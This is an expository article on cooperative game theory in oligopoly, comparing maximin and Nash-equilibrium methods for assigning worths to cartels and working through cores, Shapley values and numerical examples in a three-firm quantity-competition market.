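# Maximin and Nash equilibrium as foundations for predicting cartels in oligopoly

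## The question, the terms and the example market

An oligopoly is a market with few enough sellers that each one's choice affects the profits of the others. A cartel is a group of firms that acts as one seller and divides the joint profit among its members. One way to predict which cartels firms will form is to use cooperative game theory, the part of game theory in which players can sign binding agreements. The economist first works out what each group of firms could earn on its own, then looks for a division of the cartel's profit under which no group would do better by leaving. The first step is difficult because these earnings depend on what the firms outside the group do.

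Suppose three identical firms could earn 3,600 as a cartel, or 1,200 each if they split it equally. One firm considers staying out. It would earn nothing if the other two flooded the market until the price collapsed, 900 if all three competed independently, and 1,600 if the other two remained a cartel. Demand and costs are the same in each case, but a share of 1,200 is enough to keep the firm in the cartel only if it expects to earn 0 or 900 outside, not 1,600.

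Economists have two main methods of calculating the outside figure. The older method, maximin, uses the profit that a group can secure even if its rivals try to hurt it. The newer method uses the group's profit in a Nash equilibrium, where the rivals pursue their own profit.

Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, a survey of the field, use a similar case to separate the problem of enforcement, whether firms keep to an agreement, from the problem of formation, whether they reach one when each could go alone instead. Economists usually study enforcement with models of repeated play, in which a firm that cheats today faces punishment later. Ray and Vohra assume enforcement and study formation, as cooperative game theory generally does. This is a strong assumption for cartels. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, gives contract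 law as the typical enforcer, but in most countries today no court will uphold a contract to fix prices. The theory can therefore predict only which cartels firms would want to join if they could trust one another to comply.

### The example market

The example market has three firms that sell an identical product. The price is 130 minus their total output, or zero if total output is 130 or more. For example, if the firms sell 60 units in total, the price is 70. Each firm has a constant unit cost of 10 and no other costs.

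A cartel of all three chooses the total output, Q, that makes the joint profit as large as possible. Each unit earns the price less the cost, or 130 − Q − 10, so the joint profit is

(120 − Q) × Q = 3,600 − (Q − 60)².

The square on the right is never negative and is zero when Q is 60. The cartel therefore sells 60 units at a price of 70, makes a profit of 60 on each, and earns 3,600. This is the monopoly profit, which a single owner of all three firms would also earn. Because the firms have equal costs, their joint profit depends only on total output, so no other arrangement can earn them more. They have no reason to doubt that a full cartel is best for them as a group, but it is an open question whether they can share the 3,600 in a way that keeps every firm in the cartel.

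In a variant of the market, the firms have unit costs of 10, 20 and 30, and everything else is the same. The full cartel now leaves all production to the firm with the cost of 10, because each unit made by the next cheapest firm would cost 10 more. The cartel again sells 60 units at 70 and earns 3,600. Chan, who works with a market of this type for any number of firms, writes the monopoly profit as (a − c₁)²/4b, where a is the price at which demand falls to zero (130 here), b is the fall in price for each extra unit (1 here) and c₁ is the lowest unit cost. The two firms with higher costs produce nothing, and the cartel pays them to stay idle. How much it should pay them is harder to decide than in the market with equal costs, where symmetry suggests a third each. The variant is useful because a method that awards the firm with a cost of 30 as much as the firm with a cost of 10 would need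 justification.

### The terms

Firms in an oligopoly can compete in quantities or in prices. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total amount. If the three firms produce 20, 30 and 40 units, the price is 40. In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and buyers go to the cheapest seller, so a firm charging 40 sells nothing if a rival charges 39.

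A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the example market with equal costs, 30 units from each firm is a Nash equilibrium of quantity competition. If two firms sell 60 units between them, the third faces a price of 70 minus its own output q and earns a profit of (60 − q) × q, which is largest when q is 30. A player can also be a cartel. A cartel of two counts as one player and chooses both members' outputs to maximise their joint profit. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) proves that a quantity game among identical firms has exactly one Nash equilibrium under standard conditions on demand and cost. This matters because an economist cannot read a single profit figure for a cartel from a game that has several equilibria with different profits.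 Chan therefore requires every game among cartels to have either a single solution or solutions that all pay the same.

The maximin payoff is the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If a firm must choose between a contract that pays 50 for certain and a venture that pays 100 or nothing, depending on its rivals, its maximin payoff is 50. The minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who sees their choice and then responds as well as possible. The two can differ, as when a firm earns 1 if it chooses the same one of two products as its rival and 0 if it doesn't. If the firm must choose first, without randomising, it can guarantee only 0, which is its maximin payoff. If it chooses second, it can always match its rival and get 1, which is its minimax payoff.

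Profit is transferable when firms can pay it to one another without loss, as the working firm in the cost variant does when it pays the idle ones. The members of a cartel can then divide their total profit in any way they like, so a single number can describe what the cartel can achieve. That number is the cartel's worth, the total profit the economist assigns to it if it acts without the outsiders, the firms that do not belong to it.

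A characteristic function v gives each possible cartel S a single worth, v(S), however the outsiders group themselves. If a lone firm counts as a cartel of one, three firms can form seven cartels: three single firms, three pairs and the grand coalition of all three. A characteristic function for the example market is therefore a list of seven numbers, including 3,600 for the grand coalition. A partition function gives a cartel a separate worth for each way the outsiders may be grouped. For three firms that makes ten numbers, because a lone firm can face either two independent rivals or a cartel of two. In the example market the lone firm earns 900 in the first case and 1,600 in the second, so describing its position requires a partition function. Economists call this difference an externality, an effect that one group's agreement has on the profits of firms outside the group.

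A game is superadditive if two separate groups never lose in total by merging. For example, if two firms are worth 100 and 200 separately, they must be worth at least 300 together.

The core is the set of divisions of the grand coalition's profit that give every smaller group at least its worth, so no group can leave and make all its members better off. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition, though von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the idea earlier. The lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* illustrate it with three players who can share one dollar. Any two players can obtain α without the third, and a single player can obtain nothing. A division is in the core only if each pair receives at least α. Adding the three conditions counts every player twice, so two dollars must be at least 3α, and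 the core is empty if α exceeds two thirds of a dollar. With a monopoly profit of 3,600 in place of the dollar, the limit is 2,400, so if every pair of firms could earn more than that without the third, no division of the profit would satisfy all the pairs.

An empty core means that the grand coalition has no stable division. A core with many divisions is also a weak prediction, because it leaves the shares open. Currarini and Marini point out that the core in a quantity game of this kind can support only agreements of the whole industry, because the grand coalition has more money to distribute than any set of smaller groups and can always outbid them. Predicting that two firms will collude while the third stays out requires other tools.

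The Shapley value is the division that pays each firm its average contribution over all the orders in which the firms could join. Suppose two firms are worth 100 and 200 apart and 500 together. The smaller firm contributes 100 if it joins first and 300 if it joins second, since it then raises the total from 200 to 500, so its Shapley value is 200. The larger firm contributes 200 if it joins first and 400 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 300. Unlike the core, the Shapley value always exists and is always a single division. However, it is meant to reward each firm's contribution fairly, and some group of firms may still prefer to leave.

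Both the core and the Shapley value take the worths as their raw material. Change the worths, and the same formula returns another prediction.

### Where the two methods come from

Some settings don't require a choice between methods. *Cooperative Game Theory* gives the example of traders who exchange goods they already own. Outsiders cannot interfere with trade within a group, so the group's worth follows from its own endowments. In quantity competition, however, every outsider's output lowers the price the group receives, so the group's worth is undefined until we specify what the outsiders will produce.

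John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the characteristic function in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They were mainly concerned with zero-sum games, in which all the players' gains and losses add up to zero. They assumed that whenever a coalition formed, the remaining players would form a coalition against it, and they defined the first coalition's worth as its maximin payoff in the resulting two-sided contest. This assumption is reasonable in a zero-sum game because the other players together lose whatever the coalition wins, so they share an interest in keeping its winnings down.

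In such a contest, maximin and Nash equilibrium give the same figure. The following example shows why. A cartel chooses between plans A and B, the outsiders choose between replies X and Y, and all the money the cartel gains comes from the outsiders.

| | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 5 |
| Plan B | 1 | 6 |

The entries are the cartel's gains. Plan A guarantees the cartel 3 and plan B only 1, so its maximin payoff is 3. If both sides pursue their own interest, the outsiders choose X, because they lose less under X than under Y whichever plan the cartel adopts. The cartel's best response to X is plan A, so the Nash equilibrium payoff is also 3. Outsiders who want to save money behave the same as outsiders who want to hurt the cartel, because the cartel's gain is their loss. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two payoffs are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely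 many options, provided that players may randomise.

Suppose instead that reply X costs the outsiders 10 in lost business and reply Y costs them nothing, while the cartel's gains stay the same as in the table. The cartel's maximin payoff is still 3, because it doesn't depend on the outsiders' profits. But outsiders who care about profit now choose Y. The cartel's best plan against Y is B, so the cartel earns 6 in the Nash equilibrium.

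Markets resemble this second case. The three firms in the example market can earn a joint profit of up to 3,600, or make a joint loss if they produce too much, so one firm's loss need not be another's gain. Outsiders that produce enough to leave a rival without profit also eliminate their own margin.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that most economic situations are not zero-sum. As Chan recounts it, they brought these situations under the theory by adding a fictitious player who has no influence on the play and whose gains and losses balance the books. If the three firms earn 3,600, the fictitious player loses 3,600, and the game of four players is zero-sum. They then assigned worths by maximin as before. If the fictitious player is placed on the outsiders' side, that side's combined payoff is the outsiders' profit minus everybody's profit, which is the cartel's profit with a minus sign.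 The enlarged opposition therefore gains by every unit of harm to the cartel, even when the real outsiders ruin themselves in the process. The device thus brings into a market the hostility that made sense in a zero-sum game. Chan reports that neither of the two functions von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained this way was much used as a tool.

Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, dropped the fictitious player and applied the guarantee directly to games that need not be zero-sum. Aumann's 1961 paper, whose basic ideas he credits jointly to Peleg and himself, defines two versions of the guarantee. A coalition is α-effective for a list of payoffs if it has one joint strategy that gives each member at least the listed amount whatever the others do. It is β-effective if, for every strategy of the others, it has a reply that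 gives each member at least that amount. For a cartel with transferable profit, the α version leads to the maximin worth, or alpha worth, and the β version to the minimax worth, or beta worth. Aumann thought the β version might prove more significant because he had found a link between it and stable behaviour in infinitely repeated games. According to Chan, later authors mostly adopted the α version.

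The Nash route began about two decades later. Currarini and Marini credit Tatsuro Ichiishi, in a 1983 book, with first defining a coalition's worth as its equilibrium payoff in a game between coalitions whose members cooperate with each other. This definition determines how outsiders behave but not how they group themselves. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, studied several notions of a stable arrangement of players into groups, and two assumptions about outsiders take their names from that work. Under the gamma assumption, after a group leaves the grand coalition, the remaining firms all act separately. Under the delta assumption, they stay together as one cartel. A single firm that leaves the example cartel earns 900 under gamma and 1,600 under delta.

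Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, combined the Nash worth with the core. Their players are countries whose pollution drifts across borders, so the problem has the same structure as an oligopoly, where each player's output harms all the others. They objected that worst-case worths had made the core useless for predicting what countries would agree on, because in Karl-Göran Mäler's earlier study of acid rain it contained every efficient outcome. They also questioned why countries outside a coalition would choose emissions that damage themselves, and why the coalition would expect them to. In their gamma characteristic function, the coalition maximises its members' total payoff, each outsider maximises its own, and the worth is the coalition's payoff in the resulting Nash equilibrium. They concede that this worth is still somewhat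 pessimistic, since a coalition generally does better when the outsiders form groups of their own, as the gap between 900 and 1,600 illustrates.

Gamma and delta each assume one grouping of the outsiders and so produce a characteristic function. Chan prefers to keep the whole partition function, with a Nash equilibrium worth for every grouping, because any single assumption about the outsiders may hide the externalities. Maximin gives each cartel only one worth, because what a cartel can guarantee itself against the worst the outsiders can do does not depend on how they are grouped. It therefore shows no externalities, even in a market with many of them.

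### The steps of a prediction

With either method the work proceeds in the same order.

1. Specify the market: the demand, each firm's cost, and whether firms choose quantities or prices.
2. Choose the outsiders' behaviour, both what they aim at (harm to the cartel or their own profit) and how they group themselves.
3. Compute the worth of every cartel under those assumptions.
4. Solve for the stable divisions of the grand coalition's profit, usually by finding the core, and compare them with a standard of fairness such as the Shapley value.
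5. Check the result against evidence from experiments and from cartels on record.

The two methods differ mainly at the second step, where a group that is thinking of leaving must forecast how the firms outside it will organise themselves. Ray and Vohra call this the prediction problem. They regard fixed rules such as gamma and delta as shortcuts, and would rather derive the outsiders' response from the outsiders' own incentives.

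Some economists skip the third step. In the procedure above, the economist supposes that each cartel forms and asks what it would earn. Chan contrasts this with a line of work, from Herbert Scarf (1971) to Ray and Vohra (1997), that derives the stable outcome directly from the underlying game. The direct method can work even when a cartel's worth is indeterminate, as long as its members would never want to form it. But a table of worths lets an economist try several notions of stability and fairness without solving the market again each time. It also keeps the assumption about outsiders explicit, so a critic can replace it and recompute the table.

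## Working out a cartel's worth by maximin

The maximin calculation treats the market as a contest between two sides, the cartel S and all the outsiders together, with the cartel's profit as the only stake. Let q be the cartel's total output and z the outsiders' total output. In the example market with equal costs, the cartel's profit is

π(q, z) = (P − 10) × q,

where P is the price at a total output of q + z. The two versions of the worth are

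- alpha worth: v_α(S) = max over q of [min over z of π(q, z)]
- beta worth: v_β(S) = min over z of [max over q of π(q, z)]

Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, interpret the formulas as differing in who commits to an output first, the cartel under alpha and the outsiders under beta.

The alpha calculation has two steps, which Zhao (1999) sets out separately in *The existence of TU α-core in normal form games* ("TU" stands for transferable utility, the general term for transferable profit). The first is to find the outsiders' most harmful reply to each output the cartel might choose, which gives the profit the cartel can count on at that output. The second is to pick the output with the highest guaranteed profit. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so both formulas reduce to ordinary profit maximisation and give 3,600.

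### Unlimited capacity

Suppose first that every firm can produce as much as it likes. If a lone firm plans to sell 40 units, its rivals can sell another 90, which drives the price to zero and leaves the firm with a loss of 400, its whole production cost. If it plans to sell 10 units, it can lose 100. It can rule out a loss only by planning to sell nothing, so the alpha worth of a lone firm is 0.

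The beta worth is also 0. If the rivals sell 120 units, the price is 10 before the firm has sold anything, and each unit it adds pushes the price below cost, so its best reply is to sell nothing. A pair of firms is no better off, because a single outsider can produce 120 units. The threat to flood the market is hard to believe, but the formulas don't include the outsiders' own losses.

Chan makes the same argument for any number of firms and concludes that every cartel that leaves out at least one firm is worth 0. With three firms, the characteristic function assigns 0 to each single firm and each pair, and 3,600 to the cartel of all three. A division of the 3,600 is then in the core as long as no firm receives a negative amount. The core therefore includes both equal shares and a division that gives one firm everything.

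The Shapley value picks out one division by giving each firm its average contribution across the six orders in which the three firms can join. In each order the first two firms add nothing and the last adds 3,600, because the cartel is incomplete until the last firm joins. Each firm comes last in two orders, so it gets a third of 3,600, or 1,200.

That seems reasonable for identical firms, but the result is the same when the unit costs are 10, 20 and 30. The firm with a cost of 30 can still sell 120 units and hold the other two to zero profit. It would lose 20 on each unit, or 2,400 in total, but the formulas leave out this loss. The three-firm cartel is again worth 3,600 and every smaller coalition zero, so the Shapley value again gives each firm 1,200. The core even contains divisions that give nothing to the firm with a cost of 10, although that firm makes all 60 units the cartel sells.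 Chan takes the equal shares and the unrestricted core as evidence that maximin suits markets badly, and credits Debraj Ray with making the point earlier.

### Limited capacity

The zeros depend on the outsiders' ability to produce 120 units. If each firm can instead make at most 50, the outsiders do the most harm by selling all they can make, since each extra unit lowers the price for the cartel.

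A lone firm faces two outsiders who sell 100 units. The price is 30 − q, its margin is 20 − q, and its profit is

(20 − q) × q = 100 − (q − 10)².

A single firm sells 10 units and earns 100. A pair faces one outsider, which sells 50 units. If the pair sells q units, its margin on each is 70 − q, so it sells 35 units and earns 35 × 35 = 1,225. In general, if the outsiders' full output leaves a margin of M on the cartel's first unit, the cartel sells M/2 units and earns (M/2)², provided it has the capacity to make that many.

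If each firm has a capacity of 40, the margins are 40 for a lone firm and 80 for a pair, so the worths are 400 and 1,600. If each has a capacity of 60, two outsiders can again supply 120 units, so a lone firm is worth 0. One outsider can supply only 60, so a pair is still worth 900. The table adds three other capacities and shows how far a firm's share can vary within the core when costs are equal.

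| Capacity of each firm | Worth of a lone firm | Worth of a pair | A firm's share in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 900 | 2,025 | 900 to 1,575 |
| 40 | 400 | 1,600 | 400 to 2,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,225 | 100 to 2,375 |
| 60 | 0 | 900 | 0 to 2,700 |
| 120 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3,600 |

The lower end of each range is what the firm could secure alone. The other two firms would leave if they received less between them than they are worth as a pair, so the upper end is 3,600 minus that worth.

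The core shrinks as capacity falls because the outsiders can do less damage. That damage depends on their spare capacity, the amount they could sell beyond what they would sell in ordinary competition. Three independent firms in this market each sell 30 units and earn 900. When each firm's capacity is 50, two hostile outsiders can add 40 units to their usual 60, reducing a lone firm's worst-case profit to 100. When capacity is 30, the outsiders cannot sell more than usual, so their most harmful output is the one they would have chosen anyway, and the lone firm's maximin worth is also 900.

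At a capacity of 20, the core contains only the equal division. The industry can then produce only 60 units, the monopoly output, so each firm sells all it can make and earns 1,200 with or without a cartel. In this market, then, maximin predicts the division of profit most precisely when the firms have nothing to gain by colluding. A typical cartel holds back output that its members could produce, and the more it holds back, the less precisely maximin predicts how they will divide the profit.

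The profit a firm can guarantee itself depends on its rivals' capacity as well as its own cost. Zhao gives an example with two firms and a price of 6 minus total output. The first firm has a unit cost of 1 and can make 3 units, and the second has a unit cost of 2 and can make 4. If the second firm sells all 4 of its units, the first firm's margin starts at 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. If the first firm sells all 3 of its units, the second firm's margin starts at 6 − 3 − 2 = 1. The second firm's extra capacity exactly offsets its higher cost, so each firm can guarantee itself 0.25. If they colluded, however, the first firm would do all the production, and together they would earn 6.25. The core contains every division of that profit that gives each firm at least 0.25.

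### Unequal costs with limited capacity

Capacity limits also allow differences in cost to affect the worths. Norde, Pham Do and Tijs (2000), in *Oligopoly Games With and Without Transferable Technologies*, give a formula for the worths in markets with linear demand and any combination of unit costs and capacities. They distinguish markets where cartel members can adopt the lowest-cost member's production method from markets where they cannot. For example, potato farmers can teach each other at no cost how to sow and irrigate, but Norway can't pump oil as cheaply as Saudi Arabia even if the two cooperate.

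In the example market, the three firms have costs of 10, 20 and 30, and each has a capacity of 50. If they cannot share methods, the firms are worth 100, 25 and 0 alone. A pair that includes the lowest-cost firm is worth 1,225, and the remaining pair is worth 900. The full cartel makes 50 units at a cost of 10 each and 5 more at 20 each, sells them all at 75, and earns 3,525.

The Shapley value is now 1,312.50 for the firm with a cost of 10, 1,112.50 for the firm with a cost of 20 and 1,100 for the firm with a cost of 30. The ranking is sensible, but the differences are small. Most of each firm's value still comes from the orders in which it joins last, where the lowest-cost firm adds 2,625 and each of the others adds 2,300. If the firms could share methods, the grand coalition's worth would rise to 3,600, the worth of every other coalition would stay the same, and each firm's Shapley value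 would rise by 25.

Norde and colleagues prove that the game without shared methods is always convex, which means that a firm adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. In the market with equal costs and a capacity of 50, for example, a firm adds 100 on its own, 1,125 when it joins one other firm and 2,375 when it joins two. In a convex game the Shapley value, which rewards firms for their contributions, always lies in the core, so it is also stable.

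Shared methods can break this pattern. Norde and colleagues use a market where the price is 60 minus total output, the unit costs are 2, 4 and 16, and the capacities are 14, 8 and 12. These are the worths:

| Cartel | Separate methods | Shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 336 | 336 |
| Firm 2 | 176 | 176 |
| Firm 3 | 121 | 121 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 512 | 528 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 520 | 625 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 321 | 440 |
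| All three | 776 | 841 |

With shared methods, firm 2 adds 319 when it joins firm 3 alone but only 216 when it joins firms 1 and 3. Firm 2's method is much cheaper than firm 3's, but firm 1's is cheaper still, so firm 2's method is of no use once firm 1 has joined. Another 1999 paper by Zhao, *A necessary and sufficient condition for the convexity in oligopoly games*, identifies exactly which costs, capacities and demand make an oligopoly game convex. The Shapley value can lie in the core even when a game is not convex. In the market with shared methods, the Shapley value gives firms 1 and 3 about 625.17 together, just above the 625 they could secure by leaving.

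### Why the order of moves makes no difference

In general, the alpha worth can't exceed the beta worth. The beta worth assumes that the cartel sees the outsiders' output before choosing its own. The cartel can still choose the output it would have chosen without that information, so the information can raise its worth but can't lower it.

In the example market, replacing alpha worth with beta worth doesn't help. Suppose each capacity is 50 and a lone firm commits to 10 units. In the worst case the outsiders sell 100 units and the firm earns 100, so its alpha worth is at least 100. If the outsiders instead commit to 100 units, the firm's best reply earns 100, so its beta worth is at most 100. Since alpha cannot exceed beta, both are exactly 100.

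The argument works because the outsiders' full output hurts the cartel most, whatever the cartel does. Norde and colleagues prove that the two worths are equal whenever the outsiders have such an action, and apply the result to markets with linear demand, with and without shared methods. Hirai (2016), in *Single-payoff farsighted stable sets in strategic games with dominant punishment strategies*, uses Mikio Nakayama's term "dominant punishment strategy" for an action that hurts all other players most, however they act. A firm that profits only by matching its rival's product faces no dominant punishment, because the rival product that hurts it depends on the product it chooses.

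Randomisation can also remove the difference between the alpha and beta worths. When profit is transferable, the contest over a cartel's worth is zero-sum, so by von Neumann's theorem the two worths are equal under randomisation if both sides have finitely many options. Aumann found that a difference can remain in games where partners cannot pay one another. In quantity competition, the two worths are equal even without randomisation.

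Zhao (1999), in *A β-core existence result and its application to oligopoly markets*, showed that the alpha core and the beta core are the same in any market where the firms sell an identical product and profit is transferable.

Currarini and Marini contradict themselves. They introduce the two functions by saying that, in their quantity game, alpha is strictly below beta for every cartel smaller than the whole industry. A few pages later, with linear demand, they set both worths to zero and conclude that the two cores have minimal predictive power. The earlier statement is wrong. Their firms sell an identical product and the price falls as output rises, so outsiders hurt a cartel most by producing at full capacity, whatever the cartel does, and the two worths are equal. The zeros are correct only if the outsiders can flood the market. With tighter capacity limits, the worths would be positive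 but still equal.

Many authors add to the confusion by using "maximin" and "minimax" loosely. Chan attributes the alpha function to "minimax outcomes" in one passage and to "maximin outcomes" in the next. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe both functions as resting on "min-max behaviour", and they define beta as the highest payoff a coalition can achieve independently of the outsiders' strategies, which would fit alpha just as well. The formula is a safer guide than the name. Its outer operator belongs to the side that moves first, so "max min" means that the cartel commits before the outsiders do. Confusing the two doesn't change the cartel's worth in this market, but it could in a market without a dominant punishment.

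### When the core exists

Hirai shows that maximin worths are always superadditive. If two cartels merge, they can keep doing what each did before. Their separate guarantees held whatever everyone else did, including the other cartel, so the merged cartel is guaranteed at least their sum. But superadditivity does not ensure a core, because every pair could still be worth more than 2,400, the limit for a core in the example market.

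Zhao's paper on the alpha core gives conditions that rule this out. The core of an oligopoly game is non-empty if the price falls as total output rises and each firm's profit is a continuous and concave function of all the firms' outputs. Concavity means that a firm's profit at the average of two lists of outputs is at least the average of its profits at the two lists. The proof averages the outputs that smaller groups would choose into a plan for the whole industry. Concavity ensures that the industry earns at least as much under this plan as the groups' guarantees require. His theorem for games in general also requires the action that most harms a coalition's total payoff to be the one that most harms each member. This holds in any such oligopoly because a lower price hurts every seller. The beta paper has a parallel theorem, and continuous and concave profits are again sufficient in an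 oligopoly.

The concavity condition is stricter than it looks, and the example market fails it. If a firm sells 10 units and its rivals sell 100, it earns 100. If it sells 30 and they sell 40, it earns 1,500. Concavity requires the firm to earn at least the average of these profits, 800, at the average outputs of 20 for the firm and 70 for its rivals, but it earns only 600 there. Zhao's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the textbook market with linear demand and constant unit costs.

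Norde and colleagues cover that case, showing that with linear demand and constant unit costs, the core is non-empty for any costs and capacities, whether or not the firms share methods. When the firms do share methods, one division is always in the core. The firms join in order of cost, lowest first, and each receives the amount it adds to the cartel's worth. In their market this gives 336 to firm 1, 192 to firm 2 and 313 to firm 3. An earlier paper, *A Cooperative Analysis of Covert Collusion in Oligopolistic Industries* (Zhao, 1997), proves that linear markets also have a non-empty alpha core under covert collusion, in which firms coordinate their outputs but make no payments to each other.

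Zhao accepts the criticism that maximin worths are too low and the resulting core too large, but argues that this makes the existence of the core a better necessary condition for a merger or cartel of the whole industry. If no division satisfies groups that expect the worst, none will satisfy groups that expect more. The logic is sound, but the test can only rule cartels out. Every market with linear demand and constant unit costs passes it, so we can't use it to predict which of these markets are likely to produce a full cartel.

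## Working out a cartel's worth by Nash equilibrium when firms choose quantities

To find a cartel's Nash worth, an economist first specifies how all the firms in the market are grouped, including those outside the cartel, and treats each group as one player. Each group chooses the output that maximises its own profit, given what the other groups produce. The cartel's worth is its profit when all the groups do this at once. The calculation excludes the threat to flood the market, which drove the maximin worths to zero.

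### From a grouping to a worth

Take any number of firms with constant unit costs and no capacity limits, and let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output. A group leaves all its production to its cheapest member, so group S has a single unit cost, c_S, the lowest among its members. If it sells q_S units, its profit is

(a − bQ − c_S) × q_S.

One more unit earns the group the price less the cost, but it also lowers the price by b on all the units the group already sells. At the best output the gain and the loss are equal:

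a − bQ − c_S = b × q_S.

This is the group's first-order condition. The left side is its margin, the price minus its unit cost. In the example market b is 1, so the number of units each group sells equals its margin.

Every group has a condition of this kind. If there are m groups and their unit costs add up to C, the sum of the m conditions is

m × (a − bQ) − C = bQ.

Solving for Q and then for the price p gives

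Q = (ma − C) / ((m + 1)b) and p = (a + C) / (m + 1).

A group's profit is its margin times its output, which is the margin squared and divided by b. Substituting the price gives the formula that Chan derives for the worth of cartel S:

worth of S = (a + the other groups' costs − m × c_S)² / ((m + 1)² × b).

If the three firms in the example market all have a cost of 10 and act separately, the price is (130 + 30)/4 = 40. Each firm has a margin of 30 and earns 900. With two groups, the price is (130 + 20)/3 = 50 and each group earns 40 × 40 = 1,600, whether it has one member or two. A single group of all three firms earns the monopoly profit of 3,600.

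### When every group produces

The formula is valid only if every group sells something. Chan therefore assumes that each group's unit cost satisfies

c_S < (a + the other groups' costs) / m.

The right side is the price the other groups would reach if S were absent, so a group produces if it can make a unit for less than that price. For example, two separate firms with costs of 10 and 20 would reach a price of 53.33 on their own, so a third firm would produce if its cost were 30 but not if it were 60.

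For the firm with a cost of 60, the formula gives a price of 55 and an output of −5. The margin is also −5, and squaring it gives a profit of 25, although the firm would really sell nothing and earn nothing. Checking the highest-cost firm when all the firms are separate is enough, because the price is then at its lowest.

Abe (2021), in *Cartel Formation in Cournot Competition with Asymmetric Costs*, overlooks the condition. Abe studies a market in which one firm has a lower unit cost than all the others, and divides its cost advantage by the gap between a and the others' unit cost. Abe concludes that the low-cost firm does better alone than in a merger if this ratio exceeds 1. But Abe's solution then gives the other firms negative outputs. These firms would sell nothing, and the low-cost firm would earn the monopoly profit with or without a merger.

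### The need for a single equilibrium

A cartel has a definite worth only if the game between the groups has one equilibrium, or several that give the cartel the same profit. Suppose any group that produces must first buy a licence for 2,000. If a cartel of two firms sells 60 units, the third firm could earn at most 900 before paying for a licence, so it stays out and the cartel earns 1,600 after paying for its own. If the third firm sells 60 units, the cartel stays out for the same reason. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the cartel earns 1,600 in one and nothing in the other.

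Earlier work on coalitions mostly assumed a unique equilibrium or proved it for one simple market, according to Finus, von Mouche and Rundshagen, in *On Uniqueness of Coalitional Equilibria*. They find that the existence of an equilibrium is rarely a problem. Uniqueness is harder to prove because a group chooses a list of outputs, one for each member, and not a single number. In quantity competition with an identical product, they prove that every grouping has exactly one equilibrium under three conditions:

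- each firm's output has an upper limit
- each extra unit costs a firm more than the one before
- the price falls as total output rises, at a steady or increasing rate.

Constant unit costs violate the second condition. Two firms with a unit cost of 10 earn the same joint profit whether they divide an output of 40 units equally or one of them produces it all, so the game has many equilibria. A more general theorem by Finus and colleagues shows that, in such cases, each group's total output is the same in every equilibrium. Currarini and Marini write that uniqueness carries over from single firms to cartels under the same conditions. With constant costs, this is true of each cartel's total output but not of its members' outputs, and the totals are enough to determine the worths.

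For linear demand there is a shorter proof. At any price p, a group in the example market wants to sell p − c_S units if its cost is below p, and nothing otherwise. As the price rises, the total that the groups want to sell rises and the amount that buyers will take, 130 − p, falls, so the two can be equal at only one price. That price determines every group's profit. The proof also covers markets in which some groups stay out.

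### The worths in the example market

With equal costs, a group's worth depends only on how many groups there are, not on its rivals' spare capacity. If each firm's capacity rises from 50 to 500 units, a lone firm's maximin worth falls from 100 to 0, but all the Nash worths stay the same because no group wants to use the extra capacity.

With costs of 10, 20 and 30, the groups' costs matter too. The table gives the worths for every grouping.

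| Grouping | Price | Worth of each group |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 47.50 | Firm 1: 1,406.25; firm 2: 756.25; firm 3: 306.25 |
| Firms 1 and 2 together | 56.67 | Pair: 2,177.78; firm 3: 711.11 |
| Firms 1 and 3 together | 53.33 | Pair: 1,877.78; firm 2: 1,111.11 |
| Firms 2 and 3 together | 53.33 | Pair: 1,111.11; firm 1: 1,877.78 |
| All together | 70.00 | Cartel: 3,600 |

Maximin with unlimited capacity gave every firm acting alone a worth of zero, whatever its cost, but in a Nash equilibrium a low-cost firm earns much more than a high-cost one.

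The result is a partition function, since firm 1 alone is worth 1,406.25 if its rivals are separate and 1,877.78 if they merge.

Firm 1 alone, facing a cartel of firms 2 and 3, is also worth the same as a cartel of firms 1 and 3. In both cases one active firm has a cost of 10, the other has a cost of 20, and firm 3 is idle. Firm 1 benefits because firm 3 closes, and the two need not be in the same cartel for that to happen. If they formed a cartel, firm 1 would have to give firm 3 part of the 1,877.78, but it can keep the whole amount if firm 2 pays firm 3 to close.

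The calculation assumes that a firm loses access to its partner's cheaper production when it leaves the cartel. Abe also considers a market in which a firm learns the low-cost method inside the cartel and can use it afterwards. Firms 1 and 2 earn 2,177.78 together as a cartel, compared with 2,162.50 apart before firm 2 learns firm 1's method. If they separate after firm 2 learns it, the three firms' costs are 10, 10 and 30, and firms 1 and 2 earn 1,225 each, or 2,450 together, so they would rather split. The worths now depend on which firms have colluded in the past as well as on the current grouping, but an ordinary partition function includes only the current grouping.

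### Why a merger helps the outsiders

When two groups merge, the one with the higher cost closes. The price formula shows what happens next. With m groups, (m + 1) × p equals a plus the groups' costs. If the group with cost c_k closes, the new price p′ satisfies

m × p′ = (m + 1) × p − c_k, so p′ = p + (p − c_k)/m.

The price therefore rises by the closed group's margin divided by the number of groups before the merger. In the market with unequal costs, firm 3 has a margin of 17.50 when all three firms are separate. If it merges with firm 2 and closes, the price rises by a third of that, from 47.50 to 53.33. Each remaining group's margin and output rise by the same amount as the price.

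Chan proves in general that if all groups produce, a group always earns more when its rivals form fewer, larger groups. Chan explains that a merger between rivals removes a producer without creating a stronger competitor, because this market has no economies of scale and a group's costs never fall below those of its lowest-cost member.

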